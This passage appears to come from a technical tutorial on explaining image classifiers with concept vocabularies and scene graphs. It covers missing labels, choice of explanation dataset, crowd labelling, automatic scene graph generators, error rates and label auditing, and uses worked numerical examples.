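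The definition adds three conditions. A must mark a thing as an exemplar exactly when it belongs to EN, T must not mention exemplars, and K must not mention the classes that the classifier predicts. The last condition rules out circular explanations such as "driver, because the picture shows a driver".

The definition allows the statements in A to be incorrect or incomplete. It covers both a carefully checked set of X-rays and a carelessly annotated set of holiday photographs, so the quality of the explanations depends on the quality of the annotations.

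### Explaining a scene classifier with COCO

Dervakos and colleagues tried the definition on a classifier trained on Places, a large dataset of scenes. They chose COCO photographs related to bedrooms and restaurants, automatically linked the object names to WordNet, and used WordNet's hierarchy as T. They then ran the classifier on the photographs. To explain why it classified one photograph as a bedroom rather than, say, a kitchen, they searched the photographs it classified as kitchens for the one with the most similar description.

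Two of the results exposed mistakes by the classifier. One bedroom needed only a child added to match a photograph wrongly labeled a "playhouse", which actually showed a bedroom with a child in it. Another needed only a cat to match a photograph wrongly labeled a "veterinarian's office".

To summarise many explanations, Dervakos and colleagues compute an importance for each concept y:

Importance(y) = (number of edits that introduce y − number of edits that remove y) / number of explanations

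The edits from "bedroom" to "kitchen" mostly removed beds, other furniture and dogs, and added refrigerators and other appliances. The edits from "bedroom" to "veterinarian's office" mostly added animals and removed furniture and electronics, but not beds. Dervakos and colleagues say this is because pictures of vets' offices tend to include beds. It seems more likely that many of these pictures showed bedrooms with pets, and that the classifier had mislabelled them, like the one with the cat.

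The second set of edits also removed the concept "kitchen". Their own definition seems to forbid this, since "kitchen" is one of the classifier's classes.

Dervakos and colleagues acknowledge that a lopsided explanation dataset could produce the same edits as a biased classifier. They repeated the vet's office experiment with Visual Genome, got very similar results, and concluded that the bias lies in the classifier. This check is limited because Visual Genome's photographs come from COCO's original pool, so the second run had new labels but pictures from the same source. If bedrooms with cats are unusual in some other way in that pool, for example because people photograph their pets from close up, the results of both runs would be wrongly attributed to the cat.

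A more direct test would be to show the classifier more bedrooms with cats, photographed in different ways, and count how many it labels as vets' offices. Dervakos and colleagues suggest this kind of follow-up for the similar case of wild animals in bedrooms.

### Why an unlabelled object is not an absent one

In description logic, a statement missing from A may be true or false. For example, the man may be wearing a helmet even if A doesn't include that statement. But the search for counterfactuals compares only the statements in A, so in practice it treats every unlabelled object as absent.

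This problem is serious in Visual Genome. Dervakos and colleagues found that a relation may be labelled in one photograph but not in a similar one. Dimitriou and colleagues drew a random sample of 500 graphs from the dataset. On average, a graph had 14.6 objects, which form nearly 200 ordered pairs, but only 8.8 relations, and more than three of its objects had no relation to any other. For a second sample, they chose denser graphs with fewer isolated objects, and their method showed its clearest advantage over plain sets of concepts on that sample. Relations are therefore likely to help less when Visual Genome graphs aren't selected this way.

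A small example shows how one missing label can distort an explanation. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "pedestrian". It shows a man in a helmet standing beside his bike, but nobody labelled the helmet. Two other photographs have the class "driver". Counting each insertion, deletion or replacement of a node or edge as one edit, the distances are:

| "Driver" photograph | Its labels | Distance if the helmet has a label | Distance if it has none |
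|---|---|---|---|
| First | (man, riding, bike), (man, wearing, helmet) | 1 | 3 |
| Second | (man, riding, bike), and a tree | 3 | 2 |

With complete labels, the first photograph is the nearest, and the explanation is short and correct, replacing only "standing beside" with "riding". Without the helmet label, reaching the first photograph also requires adding a helmet node and a "wearing" edge. If it is the only "driver" photograph in the collection, the explanation includes putting a helmet on a man who is already wearing one. If the second photograph is also available, the search selects it instead, and the explanation is to make the man ride and add a tree.

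Errors like these can cancel out over many photographs, but only if labels are missing equally often in both classes. Suppose 60% of drivers and 60% of pedestrians wear helmets, and annotators label half of the helmets in each class. A helmet then appears in 30% of the descriptions in each class. If the photographs are paired at random, as many edits add a helmet as remove one, and the importance of "helmet" is zero, as it should be.

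Now suppose annotators label 90% of the drivers' helmets, because helmets come to mind when someone is riding, but only 50% of the pedestrians'. Helmets then appear in 54% of the descriptions of drivers and 30% of those of pedestrians. With random pairs, 37.8% of the explanations add a helmet and 13.8% remove one, which gives an importance of 0.24. Helmets would seem to help make someone a driver, even though the two groups differ only in how often annotators labelled their helmets. More photographs would not help, because their labels would have the same bias.

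How strongly a missing label suggests that an object is absent depends on how the annotators worked. COCO's annotators had to say which types of object on a list were present, so a photograph with no bicycle label probably doesn't show a bicycle. Visual Genome's annotators weren't asked whether there was a helmet, so a missing helmet label is weaker evidence. If a concept is outside a dataset's vocabulary, as helmets are in COCO, a missing label is no evidence that the object is absent.

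Methods also differ in how they treat missing labels. Network Dissection scores a unit only on images with labels of the relevant kind, so it doesn't count a picture from the texture collection as a picture without wheels. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted surrogates that give every unlabelled object a zero, which treats it as absent. A builder who can't relabel a whole dataset can at least ask people to check each photograph involved for the few concepts that an explanation names.

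### One classifier, two datasets

Even with complete labels, researchers would still have to choose which photographs to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by explaining the same scene classifier with the same methods twice, once using ADE20k and once using Pascal.

The two datasets produced very different surrogates. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, as one would hope. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. For "corn field", ADE20k gave field, plant, sky and streetlight, while Pascal gave tire, sky, dog, water and signboard.

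They then applied Network Dissection with each dataset and compared the names it gave to 123 units that passed its threshold on both. The names were very different for 60 of these units according to the paper's main text, or 69 according to its appendix. Unit 239, for example, was named a detector for pool tables with ADE20k and for horses with Pascal. Names that differed only in wording, such as "plant" and "potted plant", did not count as different.

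Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the 69 units in the appendix respond to both things, and found only 7 that passed the threshold for both of their names. Some of the disagreement may come from the low threshold of 0.04. For example, unit 257 was labelled a tent detector on ADE20k with a score of 0.042, but scored 0.279 for buses on Pascal. These two results hardly contradict each other, since the bus label is a fairly good match and the tent label barely passes.

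For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed a concept activation vector from each dataset for 32 concepts. They compared the two vectors for each concept using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average cosine was 0.078 according to the paper's text and 0.087 according to its table, both of which correspond to an angle of about 85 degrees. The cosine for "rock" was slightly negative.

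The vectors did detect their concepts, averaging 92.0 on ADE20k and 88.1 on Pascal, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Each "rock" vector could pick out rocks in its own dataset, but a small step along one is hardly a step along the other, so using them can lead to different conclusions about whether rocks matter to the classifier. Concept vectors also vary with the choice of random pictures, so it would help to know how similar two vectors from separate halves of the same dataset are.

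Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the datasets differ too much in what they show. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, which may explain the link between dogs and corn fields. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show little besides a person or animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

This also makes sense of the agreement that Dervakos and colleagues found between explanations from COCO and Visual Genome, which had different labels but similar pictures. The explanations from ADE20k and Pascal, whose pictures differ, did not agree.

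### Matching the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using an explanation dataset that resembles the model's training data. To measure the resemblance, they replace the classifier's last layer, which turns its internal features into a class, with a new one trained to reproduce the original outputs on the explanation dataset. The new layer agreed with the original on 63.7% of images with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. For a bird classifier and CUB's own test images, they agreed on 89.3%.

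They treat these figures as upper bounds on how much of the model an explanation can cover. The new layer works from the classifier's rich internal features, so a surrogate given only object names should do worse. An explanation based on Pascal would then fail to match the classifier's output on more than a third of the images, however well its concepts were chosen.

The original last layer would score 100% on this test, and the new one has exactly the same form, so it could in principle have matched it. It fell short because the explanation dataset had too few images, or images of the wrong kind, to recover the original. ADE20k has almost twice as many images as Pascal, which may account for some of its lead. Some of its photographs also come from Places, the dataset on which the classifier was trained.

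Few large datasets have concept labels, as Ramaswamy and colleagues point out, and a company that offers a model over the internet may not reveal its training data. Labelling the training images would give the closest match, but they warn that the explanations may then overfit, fitting those images but failing on new ones.

An annotated dataset that closely matches the training data also preserves its misleading correlations, such as the one between riding a bike and wearing a helmet. Separating the two requires photographs that are rare in the training data, such as riders without helmets and pedestrians wearing them. Anyone building an explanation therefore needs a matching dataset to describe how the model usually behaves, and a dataset of deliberately unusual images to find out why it behaves that way.

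### Labelling only the regions that affect the output

The alternative to borrowing labels is to collect new ones for the model in question. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, keep the cost down by asking people to label only the regions that a heatmap highlights. Their method, SECA, works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for each image in a sample.
2. Ask crowd workers to draw boxes around the recognisable things in the highlighted areas and to name each one with a noun and some attributes, such as "cross" and "orange".
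3. Correct the spelling and merge similar names. A program turns each name into a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word, and groups names with similar numbers.
4. Make a table with a row for each image and a column for each concept, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Further columns hold combinations, such as "light and cross" or "no stripe".
5. Measure how strongly each column goes with the model's output, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one.

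To test SECA on models with a known bias, Balayn and colleagues printed text on photographs of pedestrians and trained networks to classify the people as male or female. In one version, every photograph of one class had a date on it, and every photograph of the other had a date and a time. SECA ranked the concepts "hour" and "minute" highest, with a Cramér's V of 0.93. It also found the biases in three harder versions, where they depended on the colour of the text or on combinations of words.

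In these tests, though, Balayn and colleagues labelled the images themselves, knowing which biases they had planted. The results show that the statistics work when the labels are good, but not that a crowd would provide such labels.

Balayn and colleagues tested the crowd separately, on a network that had to distinguish lobsters, sharks and tench, a kind of fish. They expected the network to rely on the background. The workers' labels revealed the main expected patterns, including water around sharks, grass and people around tench, and plates under lobsters. But only 48% of the concepts from the crowd's labels matched one from the researchers' labels, and the crowd's labels recovered only 61% of the researchers' concepts.

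Balayn and colleagues attribute most of this to wording. For example, the researchers wrote "shellfish" and "sauce" where workers wrote "oyster", "shrimp" and "soup". Some workers were more precise than the researchers and distinguished a shark's caudal fin from its dorsal fin. The automatic merging of names also added errors. It grouped a lobster's antenna with computer networks, and it merged "hand", "fingers" and "thumb", which loses detail that somebody might need.

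With labels for only 300 images, SECA recovered nearly all the concepts whose Cramér's V was above 0.2 in a reference set of 400, and 100 images were enough for those above 0.4. Each worker took about 28 minutes to label ten images, and three workers labelled each image, so 300 images take about 42 hours of work. Balayn and colleagues tested only tasks with two or three classes, and a classifier with 365 types of scene would presumably need far more labelled images.

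Labelling only the highlighted regions ties the labels more closely to the model than using an existing dataset does, but it makes a zero in the table harder to interpret. A zero for "helmet" may mean that the picture has no helmet, that the heatmap didn't highlight the helmet, or that the worker overlooked it.

A 1 can also mislead. In one of the tests with printed text, "coat" was significantly associated with the output because coats were next to the text and the heatmap spilled over onto them. Its Cramér's V was 0.19, and Balayn and colleagues found that the few irrelevant concepts in these tests all scored below 0.2. They could set that cut-off because they knew which concepts were irrelevant, but someone building an ordinary model wouldn't know this.

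SECA also collects no relations. A builder who needs them has to use Visual Genome despite its gaps, pay people to label pairs of objects, or have a trained model predict the scene graph.

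## Generating scene graphs automatically

A *scene graph generator* is a trained model that predicts a scene graph from pixels. Nobody had labelled the web photographs of cyclists, so Dervakos and colleagues used a generator to describe them. The same approach would work for a hundred thousand photographs. The drawback is that the explanation then depends on a second trained model, which makes its own mistakes.

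### Detecting objects, then relations

Most generators work in two stages. Chang and colleagues write the probability of a scene graph SG, given an image I, as

P(SG | I) = P(B | I) × P(O | B, I) × P(R | B, O, I)

where B stands for the boxes around the objects, O for their names and R for the relations. For the photograph of the cyclist, the steps are:

1. An object detector, often a network called Faster R-CNN, draws a box around each likely object and computes a list of features, which are numbers that summarise what the box contains.
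2. A classifier turns the features into a name and a score, such as "bike" with 0.9.
3. The generator forms every ordered pair of objects. A man, a helmet, a bike and a street make 12 pairs.
4. For each pair, a relation classifier scores every predicate in the vocabulary. Its inputs are the names of the two objects, their features, and the features of the smallest box that contains both, which is where the man's feet meet the pedals.
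5. The generator ranks the triples and keeps the ones at the top.

The usual score for the ranking, as Neau, Baloch and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Commonsense Driven Knowledge Refinements for Scene Graph Generation*, describe it, is a product:

score(subject, predicate, object) = predicate score × subject score × object score

If the detector gives the bike a low score, (man, riding, bike) drops down the list, however clearly the man is riding.

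Some two-stage generators predict names and relations together, replacing the last two factors of the probability with P(O, R | B, I). A relation can then help determine an object's name. For example, a round object on top of a head is more likely to be a helmet than a ball.

### Predicting whole triples at once

RelTR, which Yuren Cong, Michael Ying Yang and Bodo Rosenhahn released in 2022, is a one-stage generator. It starts with a fixed number of empty slots, each with room for a subject and an object, instead of listing pairs. A transformer, the type of network also used in language models, repeatedly compares the slots with the image and with each other. Each slot ends up with either a complete triple with two boxes or a marker for "no relation". During training, an algorithm matches the slots to the labelled triples as closely as possible, and the network is then adjusted to reduce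 the remaining differences.

RelTR was trained on Visual Genome, so it can learn which predicates usually go with which objects, even though it has no separate step that takes two object names and returns a predicate.

### Captioning and parsing

A scene graph can also be built from a caption. Dimitriou and colleagues used BLIP, a captioning model, to describe each cyclist photograph, and a parser to turn each caption into triples. For example, "a man riding a bike on a street" yields (man, riding, bike) and (bike, on, street).

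People tend to mention only what they find noteworthy in a caption, so graphs parsed from captions are small. For the 259 photographs, these graphs had an average of 3.2 objects and 1.8 relations, compared with 9.7 objects and 9.4 relations from RelTR. A caption will probably include "riding" but may well leave out the helmet. The parser also uses only the sentence, so its triples have no boxes. If the photograph shows two men, the graph doesn't record which one is riding.

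### Common predicates and guesses from names

VG150, the standard subset of Visual Genome for training and testing generators, has 150 object names and 50 predicates, which allow 150 × 50 × 150 = 1,125,000 different triples. Neau and colleagues point out that annotations in such datasets cover only a few tens of thousands of combinations, each with a handful of examples. A few predicates, such as "on", "has" and "near", account for most of the labels.

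"On" is common partly because it is true of many pairs, including a helmet and a head, a man and a bike, and a bike and a street. Training makes it even more common in the generated graphs. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 similar photographs of men riding bikes, and the annotators wrote "on" for 600 of them and "riding" for 400. If nothing in the pictures predicts which word an annotator chose, the generator minimises its training loss by giving "on" a probability of 0.6 and "riding" 0.4 every time. It then keeps the more probable predicate, so all 1,000 graphs contain "on" instead of "riding".

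None of these graphs is wrong, since the men are on their bikes. But "on" also describes a man sitting on a parked bike, so it is less useful for telling drivers from pedestrians.

A generator can also predict a relation without using the part of the picture that shows it. In a two-stage generator, the relation classifier receives the object names as input. If 90% of the man-and-bike pairs in its training data are labeled "riding", it can be right for 90% of them by always predicting "riding" for that pair of names. It would then be wrong for every photograph of a man standing beside a parked bike.

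Names are useful evidence, though. Chang and colleagues mention generators that label a dog sitting inside a car as driving it, a mistake that knowing what dogs usually do would prevent. But knowing what is usual can also cause mistakes when a picture is unusual. *CAGE-SGG* (Guang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator that predicts (cup, on, table) because cups are usually on tables, even though a person in the picture is holding the cup.

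### Recall and mean recall

The standard measure of a generator is Recall@K. If T is the set of triples that people labelled in an image, and Pₖ the generator's K highest-ranked triples, then

Recall@K = |T ∩ Pₖ| / |T|

A predicted triple usually counts as a match if its subject, predicate and object have the right names and each of its two boxes overlaps its labelled box with an IoU above 0.5. The benchmark averages the result over all test images.

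Common predicates dominate this average, so researchers also report *mean Recall@K*, which is the average of the recalls for each predicate. Suppose the test images contain 80 triples with "on", 15 with "riding" and 5 with "holding", and a generator finds 72, 3 and 0 of them. If we pool the images for simplicity, its recall is 75 / 100 = 75%, but its mean recall is only (90% + 20% + 0%) / 3 ≈ 37%.

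Guang and colleagues report scores on VG150 for their own generator and several earlier ones. The table shows three of these: Motifs, a two-stage generator from 2018; PE-Net, which learns a typical pattern for each predicate; and Pix2Graphs, which uses a vision-language model to write triples as text. Each cell gives Recall@50, then mean Recall@50, in percent.

| Generator | Given true boxes and names | Given true boxes | Given only the image |
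|---|---|---|---|
| Motifs | 65.2 / 14.6 | 35.8 / 7.9 | 27.4 / 6.5 |
| PE-Net | 69.8 / 23.1 | 41.7 / 14.2 | 32.4 / 12.6 |
| Pix2Graphs | 71.1 / 24.6 | 43.0 / 15.3 | 33.6 / 13.6 |
| CAGE-SGG | 73.4 / 28.5 | 45.6 / 18.9 | 35.8 / 15.9 |

The right-hand column applies to a builder with unlabelled photographs. Even the best generator in this comparison finds only about 36% of the labelled triples in its 50 highest-ranked predictions, and its mean recall, which averages over predicates, is 16%. Giving it the true boxes and names doubles its recall, so many of the misses come from errors in locating or naming objects. But its mean recall is still below 30%, so rare predicates remain hard even when the objects are right.

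Recall also doesn't count false triples. If an image has five labelled triples, a generator that finds all five among its 50 predictions scores 100%, even if the other 45 are false. This is reasonable because many of those 45 may be true relations that nobody labelled. But a builder who chooses a generator by its recall learns little about how many of its triples are false, and a false triple can end up in an explanation.

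### How errors multiply

Suppose a generator names each object correctly with a probability of 0.9 and each predicate with a probability of 0.7, and that its errors are independent. A triple needs two correct objects and a correct predicate, so it is right with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.567,

or about 57% of the time. For five triples with no objects in common, the probability that all are right is 0.567⁵ ≈ 0.059, or about 6%. For nine, roughly the average number that RelTR produced for the cyclists, it is 0.6%.

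Triples usually share objects, which helps a little. If all five describe the same man, the generator has to identify him correctly only once, and the probability that all five are right rises to 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.7)⁵ ≈ 9%. But one mistake can also make several triples wrong, as all five would be if the generator called the man a "statue".

An explanation that names a single triple needs only that triple to be right, but the method used to find the explanation may depend on the whole graph. In a counterfactual search, for example, a false triple outside the explanation can change which photograph is nearest.

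### Generating graphs with vision-language models

A generator limited to 50 predicates can't describe a man as "leaning against" his bike if that phrase isn't one of them. Open-vocabulary generators remove this limit by using vision-language models, which can produce or recognise relations in ordinary language.

Park, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Visual Genome*, used such models to produce training data on a large scale. They found that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, invented relations when it had to write a graph from scratch. Newer models may do better, but Park and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from human labels. Their process had four steps:

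1. They selected 33,000 COCO photographs that already had object labels, descriptions of regions, scene graphs and estimates of depth.
2. GPT-4V added missing relations for the main objects. It had to consider spatial, functional, interactional, social and emotional relations.
3. Rules filtered out wrong spatial relations, and a model that answers questions about pictures filtered the rest.
4. Park and colleagues trained their own model, ROBIN, on the result and ran it on 113,000 more images. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, then edited ROBIN's graphs by deleting unlikely relations and adding new ones.

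The two parts together have 146,000 images and 5.6 million relations. The graphs from the last step average 42.3 triples per image, about twice Visual Genome's 21.4 when counted the same way. GQA averages even more, at 50.6, probably because of its computed spatial relations.

Some of the new relations are hard to verify. In one photograph of people on a raft, a man is described as "sharing an experience with" his family. This is plausible, but we can't confirm it from the image, and it would be a strange reason for a classifier's output.

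Park and colleagues judge the quality of their data mainly by how well ROBIN performs after training on them. Training on the edited graphs raised its score on What's Up, a test of spatial relations, from 81.3% to 86.2%, ahead of the similar-sized models they compared it with. On CRPE, a test that includes abnormal relations in artificial pictures, it reached 68.2%, compared with 72.5% for the best of these models. The scores show that the graphs are useful for training, but they don't measure what proportion of the 5.6 million relations is true, which anyone building explanations from them needs to know.

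### Removing the evidence for a relation

Guang and colleagues built the generator CAGE-SGG to filter out relations that are merely plausible. A vision-language model proposes ten predicates for each pair of objects, and a verifier then tests whether each proposal depends on the relevant part of the picture.

The verifier first estimates what kind of evidence a predicate needs, choosing from nine kinds that include contact, support, containment and depth. For "riding", these would presumably be contact and support. It then scores the relation three times:

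- s is the score for the original picture.
- s⁻ is the score after removing or distorting the evidence, for example by erasing the place where the man touches the bike.
- s⁰ is the score after an irrelevant change, such as a new background.

If the man is really riding, s⁻ should be much lower than s, and s⁰ should be about the same. Guang and colleagues combine the three as

q = softplus(s − s⁻) − λ₁|s − s⁰|, final score = s + λ₂q

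where softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is a smooth function that is always positive, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights.

Suppose both weights are 1 and "riding" has a score of 2.0 for two photographs. For the first, removing the evidence lowers the score to −1.0, and changing the background lowers it to 1.9. Then q = 3.05 − 0.10 = 2.95, and the final score is 4.95. For the second, the generator predicted "riding" from the names, so removing the evidence leaves the score at 2.0. Changing the background again lowers it to 1.9, so q = 0.69 − 0.10 = 0.59, and the final score is 2.59.

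The formula adds more to the scores of supported relations than to those of guesses, but the guess still gains 0.59 points. If it had started at 5.0, it would have ended at 5.59 and outranked the supported relation. The check therefore makes guesses less likely to be kept, but doesn't rule them out.

Guang and colleagues tested the method on 15 rare predicates left out of training. Adding the verifier raised their mean Recall@50 from 13.6% to 16.5%. In the complete system, the check still contradicted 12.8% of the high-confidence predictions, though this figure depends on the quality of the check. The method often changes the generator's internal features rather than the image, so a lower score doesn't prove that the generator would respond the same way to a real photograph without the evidence.

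The check also tests only the generator. It can show that "riding" in the graph depends on the man's contact with the bike, but not that the classifier's output depends on it.

### Correcting graphs with rules

Neau and colleagues correct a generator's predictions afterwards, without retraining it. A program looks for three kinds of rules in the training labels:

- **Spatial rules** exclude arrangements that don't fit a predicate. For example, "wearing" requires the boxes of the person and the garment to overlap.
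- **Functional rules** limit how many subjects can have the same relation to an object, such as one wearer for each hat.
- **Logical rules** derive one relation from another. If the shelf is above the bed, the bed is below the shelf.

A logic program then searches for the graph that best fits both the generator's scores and the rules. It can delete triples and add missing ones. Neau and colleagues report consistent improvements for three generators on three datasets.

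Because the rules come from the labels, gaps in the labels can also lead to false rules. To find functional rules, the program counts how often more than N subjects have the same relation to one object. "Riding" never had more than one subject per object in the training data, so the method strictly allows only one rider per object. But two people often ride one motorbike, and 127 of the cyclist experiment's photographs show people on motorbikes. If any of those motorbikes has a passenger, the rule would delete a true triple.

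Neau and colleagues do test each rule on a generator's predictions and drop the rules that don't help. But the test uses labels from the same dataset, so it may miss the passenger too. Corrections like these make graphs more typical. That is right for most photographs but risky for unusual ones, where a classifier's reliance on a correlated object would show up.

### When an explanation describes the generator

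An explanation based on generated labels compares how two models respond to the same pictures, so a pattern in the explanation may come from the model being explained, the label generator, or both.

A hypothetical set of 100 photographs shows people with bikes, 50 on a road and 50 in a shop. On the road, 40 people are riding and 10 are standing. In the shop, 10 are trying out a bike and 40 are standing. A classifier labels every road photograph "driver" and every shop photograph "pedestrian", without using what the people are doing. The scene graph generator has learned from pictures in which people with bikes on roads are nearly always riding, so it writes "riding" for all the road photographs and "standing beside" for all the shop photographs.

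| Source of the labels | Photographs where "riding" matches "driver" | Importance of "riding" |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 100 of 100 | 1.0 |
| People | 80 of 100 | 0.6 |

Importance is measured as in the bedroom experiment, but here the photographs are paired at random. With generated labels, "riding" seems to explain the classifier perfectly, although the classifier doesn't depend on it. The correct labels contain 20 exceptions, which would lead a careful reader to look for another reason and find the road.

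If the generator's mistakes were random, they would usually make "riding" look less important. Here, however, the generator and the classifier rely on the same shortcut. A generator with better average accuracy may still make the mistakes that the two models share. Shared mistakes are plausible because many image models are first trained on the same datasets. Guang and colleagues, for example, start from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that is also a common starting point for classifiers.

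### True and detected graphs in question answering

To measure how much an imperfect graph worsens performance, researchers need a task for which the true graph is known. *Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning over Scene Graphs* (Shi, Zhang and Li, 2018) used CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-drawn pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders.

Their system, XNM, answers a question by moving weights around the graph. For "How many objects are left of the red cube?", it gives the red cube a weight of 1 and every other object 0. It then finds the edges for "left", passes the weight along them, and counts the objects that receive it. If a is the list of weights and W the table of edges, the step along the edges is

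a′ = norm(Wᵀa)

where "norm" keeps the weights between 0 and 1. Every step is visible, and if the graph and the steps are right, so is the answer.

Shi and colleagues trained and tested XNM on true graphs and, separately, on graphs from a detector that sometimes merged neighbouring objects or misplaced them. They also used a version of CLEVR that swaps colours. In its training pictures, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. Half of the test keeps these colours, and the other half exchanges them. The accuracies, with the correct steps supplied for each question, were:

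| Graph | Ordinary CLEVR | Same colours as in training | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detected | 97.9% | 98.3% | 72.2% |

Using detected graphs lowered performance by only about two percentage points on ordinary pictures. The drop was 28 points when colours were swapped, because the system no longer recognised a purple cube as a cube. Testing only on familiar pictures would not have revealed this problem.

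The "detected" graphs contained numbers rather than names. Their nodes held features of each region and their edges held differences between positions, so a person couldn't have read them as explanations. The accuracy of NS-VQA, an earlier system that did predict object names, fell even further, from 99.8% to 63.9%, so naming the objects evidently didn't protect it from the colour shortcut.

XNM also answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on VQAv2.0, a set of questions about real photographs, slightly more than the 66.3% for a model without a graph. Nobody had annotated true graphs for these photographs, so we can't tell how many of the wrong answers came from errors in the generated graphs.

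### Drivers and pedestrians with two sources of labels

The cyclist experiments test generated graphs on real photographs. Both teams used RelTR, and Dimitriou and colleagues then repeated their experiment with BLIP captions and the parser.

In both experiments with RelTR, the change from "pedestrian" to "driver" tended to remove a visible bike seat, because riders cover the seat. This reflects what a camera can see rather than what riding involves. A person writing a rule for sorting the photographs would be unlikely to include it, but it is a real difference between the two sets.

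The edits from captions were similar in meaning to those from RelTR's graphs. "Riding" was a frequent addition in both cases, while "on" was frequent only with RelTR. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods produce graphs of very different sizes. But it could reflect shared biases, since RelTR and BLIP both learned from people's descriptions of pictures.

The results were worse for single objects, where the changes were mostly noise with both sources. One change added wheels, although parked bikes have wheels too. Dimitriou and colleagues attribute overly generic triples to errors in the automatic labelling.

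The researchers had sorted the photographs by hand, so the experiments show only that generated graphs can recover much of a simple human rule about riding, a relation the generators can detect. The experiments don't show that the graphs would reveal what a neural network relies on.

Dimitriou and colleagues did use generated graphs to explain a real network in a smaller test. They took 300 frames from Action Genome, a collection of videos that mostly show people indoors, and ran a scene classifier on them. Explanations for "kitchen" often involved removing the cabinets above the counter. The researchers found the graphs satisfactory overall but noticed missing details and biases from Visual Genome, and they didn't analyse the results in depth.

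CLEVR gives builders more precise evidence than the cyclist photographs because the true graph is known, though its images are artificial. Dimitriou and colleagues could judge the edits to the realistic cyclist photographs only by common sense.

### Auditing generated labels

A builder can check the labels behind a particular explanation without relabelling the whole collection:

1. List the triples that the explanation depends on, such as (man, riding, bike) and (man, wearing, helmet).
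2. Draw 100 photographs at random from each class that the model assigned. Collect a separate set of unusual ones, such as riders without helmets and people in helmets standing beside bikes.
3. Ask two people whether each triple is true of each photograph. Don't show them the generated graph or the model's output.
4. For each triple and each class, calculate how many of the generated triples are true and how many of the true ones the generator found. Then compare the classes. If 57 of 100 generated triples are true, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a small difference between the classes means little.
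5. Test for guesses from names. For each pair of objects, look up the most common predicate in the generator's training data. Where this predicate is wrong, count how often the generator gives it anyway. For a few photographs, also erase the place where the two objects touch and check that the relation's score drops.
6. Recompute the explanation for the sample, once with the human labels and once with labels from a different source, such as captions. Drop any concept that appears only with the original generator.

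The comparison between classes in step 4 matters more than overall accuracy, because uneven errors distort an explanation just as the unevenly labelled helmets did in the previous section. The unusual photographs serve the same purpose as the swapped colours in CLEVR, so their results should be reported separately.

### Choosing between human and generated labels

Dervakos and colleagues argue that expert labels are worth their cost in critical applications such as medicine, and that generated labels can be good enough elsewhere. The choice should also depend on the content of the explanation. Human labels are better if a wrong explanation could cause harm, if the explanation depends on a rare or subtle relation, or if error rates in the audit differ between classes. Generated labels suit common objects and a first search through a large collection.

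In many projects, the best option is to let a generator find candidate explanations and have people check only the triples in those explanations. Checking two triples in all 259 cyclist photographs takes 518 yes-or-no questions, or about an hour and a half at ten seconds each.

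## Choosing which concepts to name and how finely

The builder has to make four choices about the vocabulary: its granularity, its coverage (whether it has any word for what the model responds to), its learnability (how well a simple classifier can predict a concept from image features), and its size (how many concepts an explanation may use). A dataset or generator often supplies hundreds of names but may still lack one for what the model responds to. Each choice can go wrong while the others are fine, so each needs its own check.

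### A missing word and its substitute

Suppose a model sorts 100 street photographs into two classes, A and B, with 50 in each. Of the photographs it calls A, 45 show a taxi. Of those it calls B, 45 show some other car. The remaining ten show no car at all. The simplest surrogate uses one concept and predicts A whenever that concept is present:

| Concept | Photographs in A | Photographs in B | Outputs reproduced |
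|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| Skyscraper | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| Taxi | 45 | 0 | 95% |

"Taxi" is right for 45 photographs in A and all 50 in B. "Car" is no better than a coin toss.

If the vocabulary lacks "taxi", the best available explanation is that the model calls photographs A because of skyscrapers. The skyscraper is a *proxy*, a concept that seems to explain the model's output because it tends to appear alongside the real reason. It is still a proxy even though every skyscraper label may be correct and 70% looks respectable. Once the vocabulary includes "taxi", skyscrapers don't improve the prediction. Among the photographs without a taxi, those with a skyscraper include 15 from B and at most 5 from A, so the best guess is B whether or not there is a skyscraper.

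The builder can look for a missing word in the surrogate's mistakes. The skyscraper rule gets 30 photographs wrong, 15 in A without a skyscraper and 15 in B with one. People who see the two groups side by side can describe the difference in their own words. Only five photographs in A lack a taxi, so at least 10 in the first group show one, while none in the second group do.

A vocabulary with "car" but not "taxi" covers taxis, but too coarsely. The way to check granularity is to move each concept in the explanation up and down one level of a hierarchy such as WordNet's, then refit the surrogate. Moving from "taxi" up to "car" lowers the score from 95% to 50%, so this explanation needs the finer word. For a model that separates streets from kitchens, "car" would be better, because "taxi" would miss most of the cars. The right level depends on the distinction the model makes, so no single level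 is right for a whole dataset.

An explanation that reproduces 95% of a model's outputs may still name the wrong concept. If all the taxis in the test images are yellow and nothing else is, an explanation that uses "yellow" reproduces exactly the same outputs as one that uses "taxi". Testing the model on photographs of white taxis and yellow private cars would show which concept better explains its outputs.

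### Names too rare to support a conclusion

Now suppose the annotators wrote down the make and model of every taxi and never the word "taxi". The 45 taxis then have 15 different labels, each covering three photographs. Any one label reproduces only 53% of the outputs, three in A and all 50 in B. A surrogate limited to one concept would use "skyscraper" again, and a surrogate would need seven of the taxi labels to do better.

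Each label is also too rare to be convincing. If a label had nothing to do with the model's output, the probability that its three photographs would all land in A is

(50 × 49 × 48) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.12.

With 15 such labels, we should expect about two to appear only in A by luck. Each label would have to appear in at least eight photographs for the chance that any of the 15 appears only in A by luck to fall below 5%.

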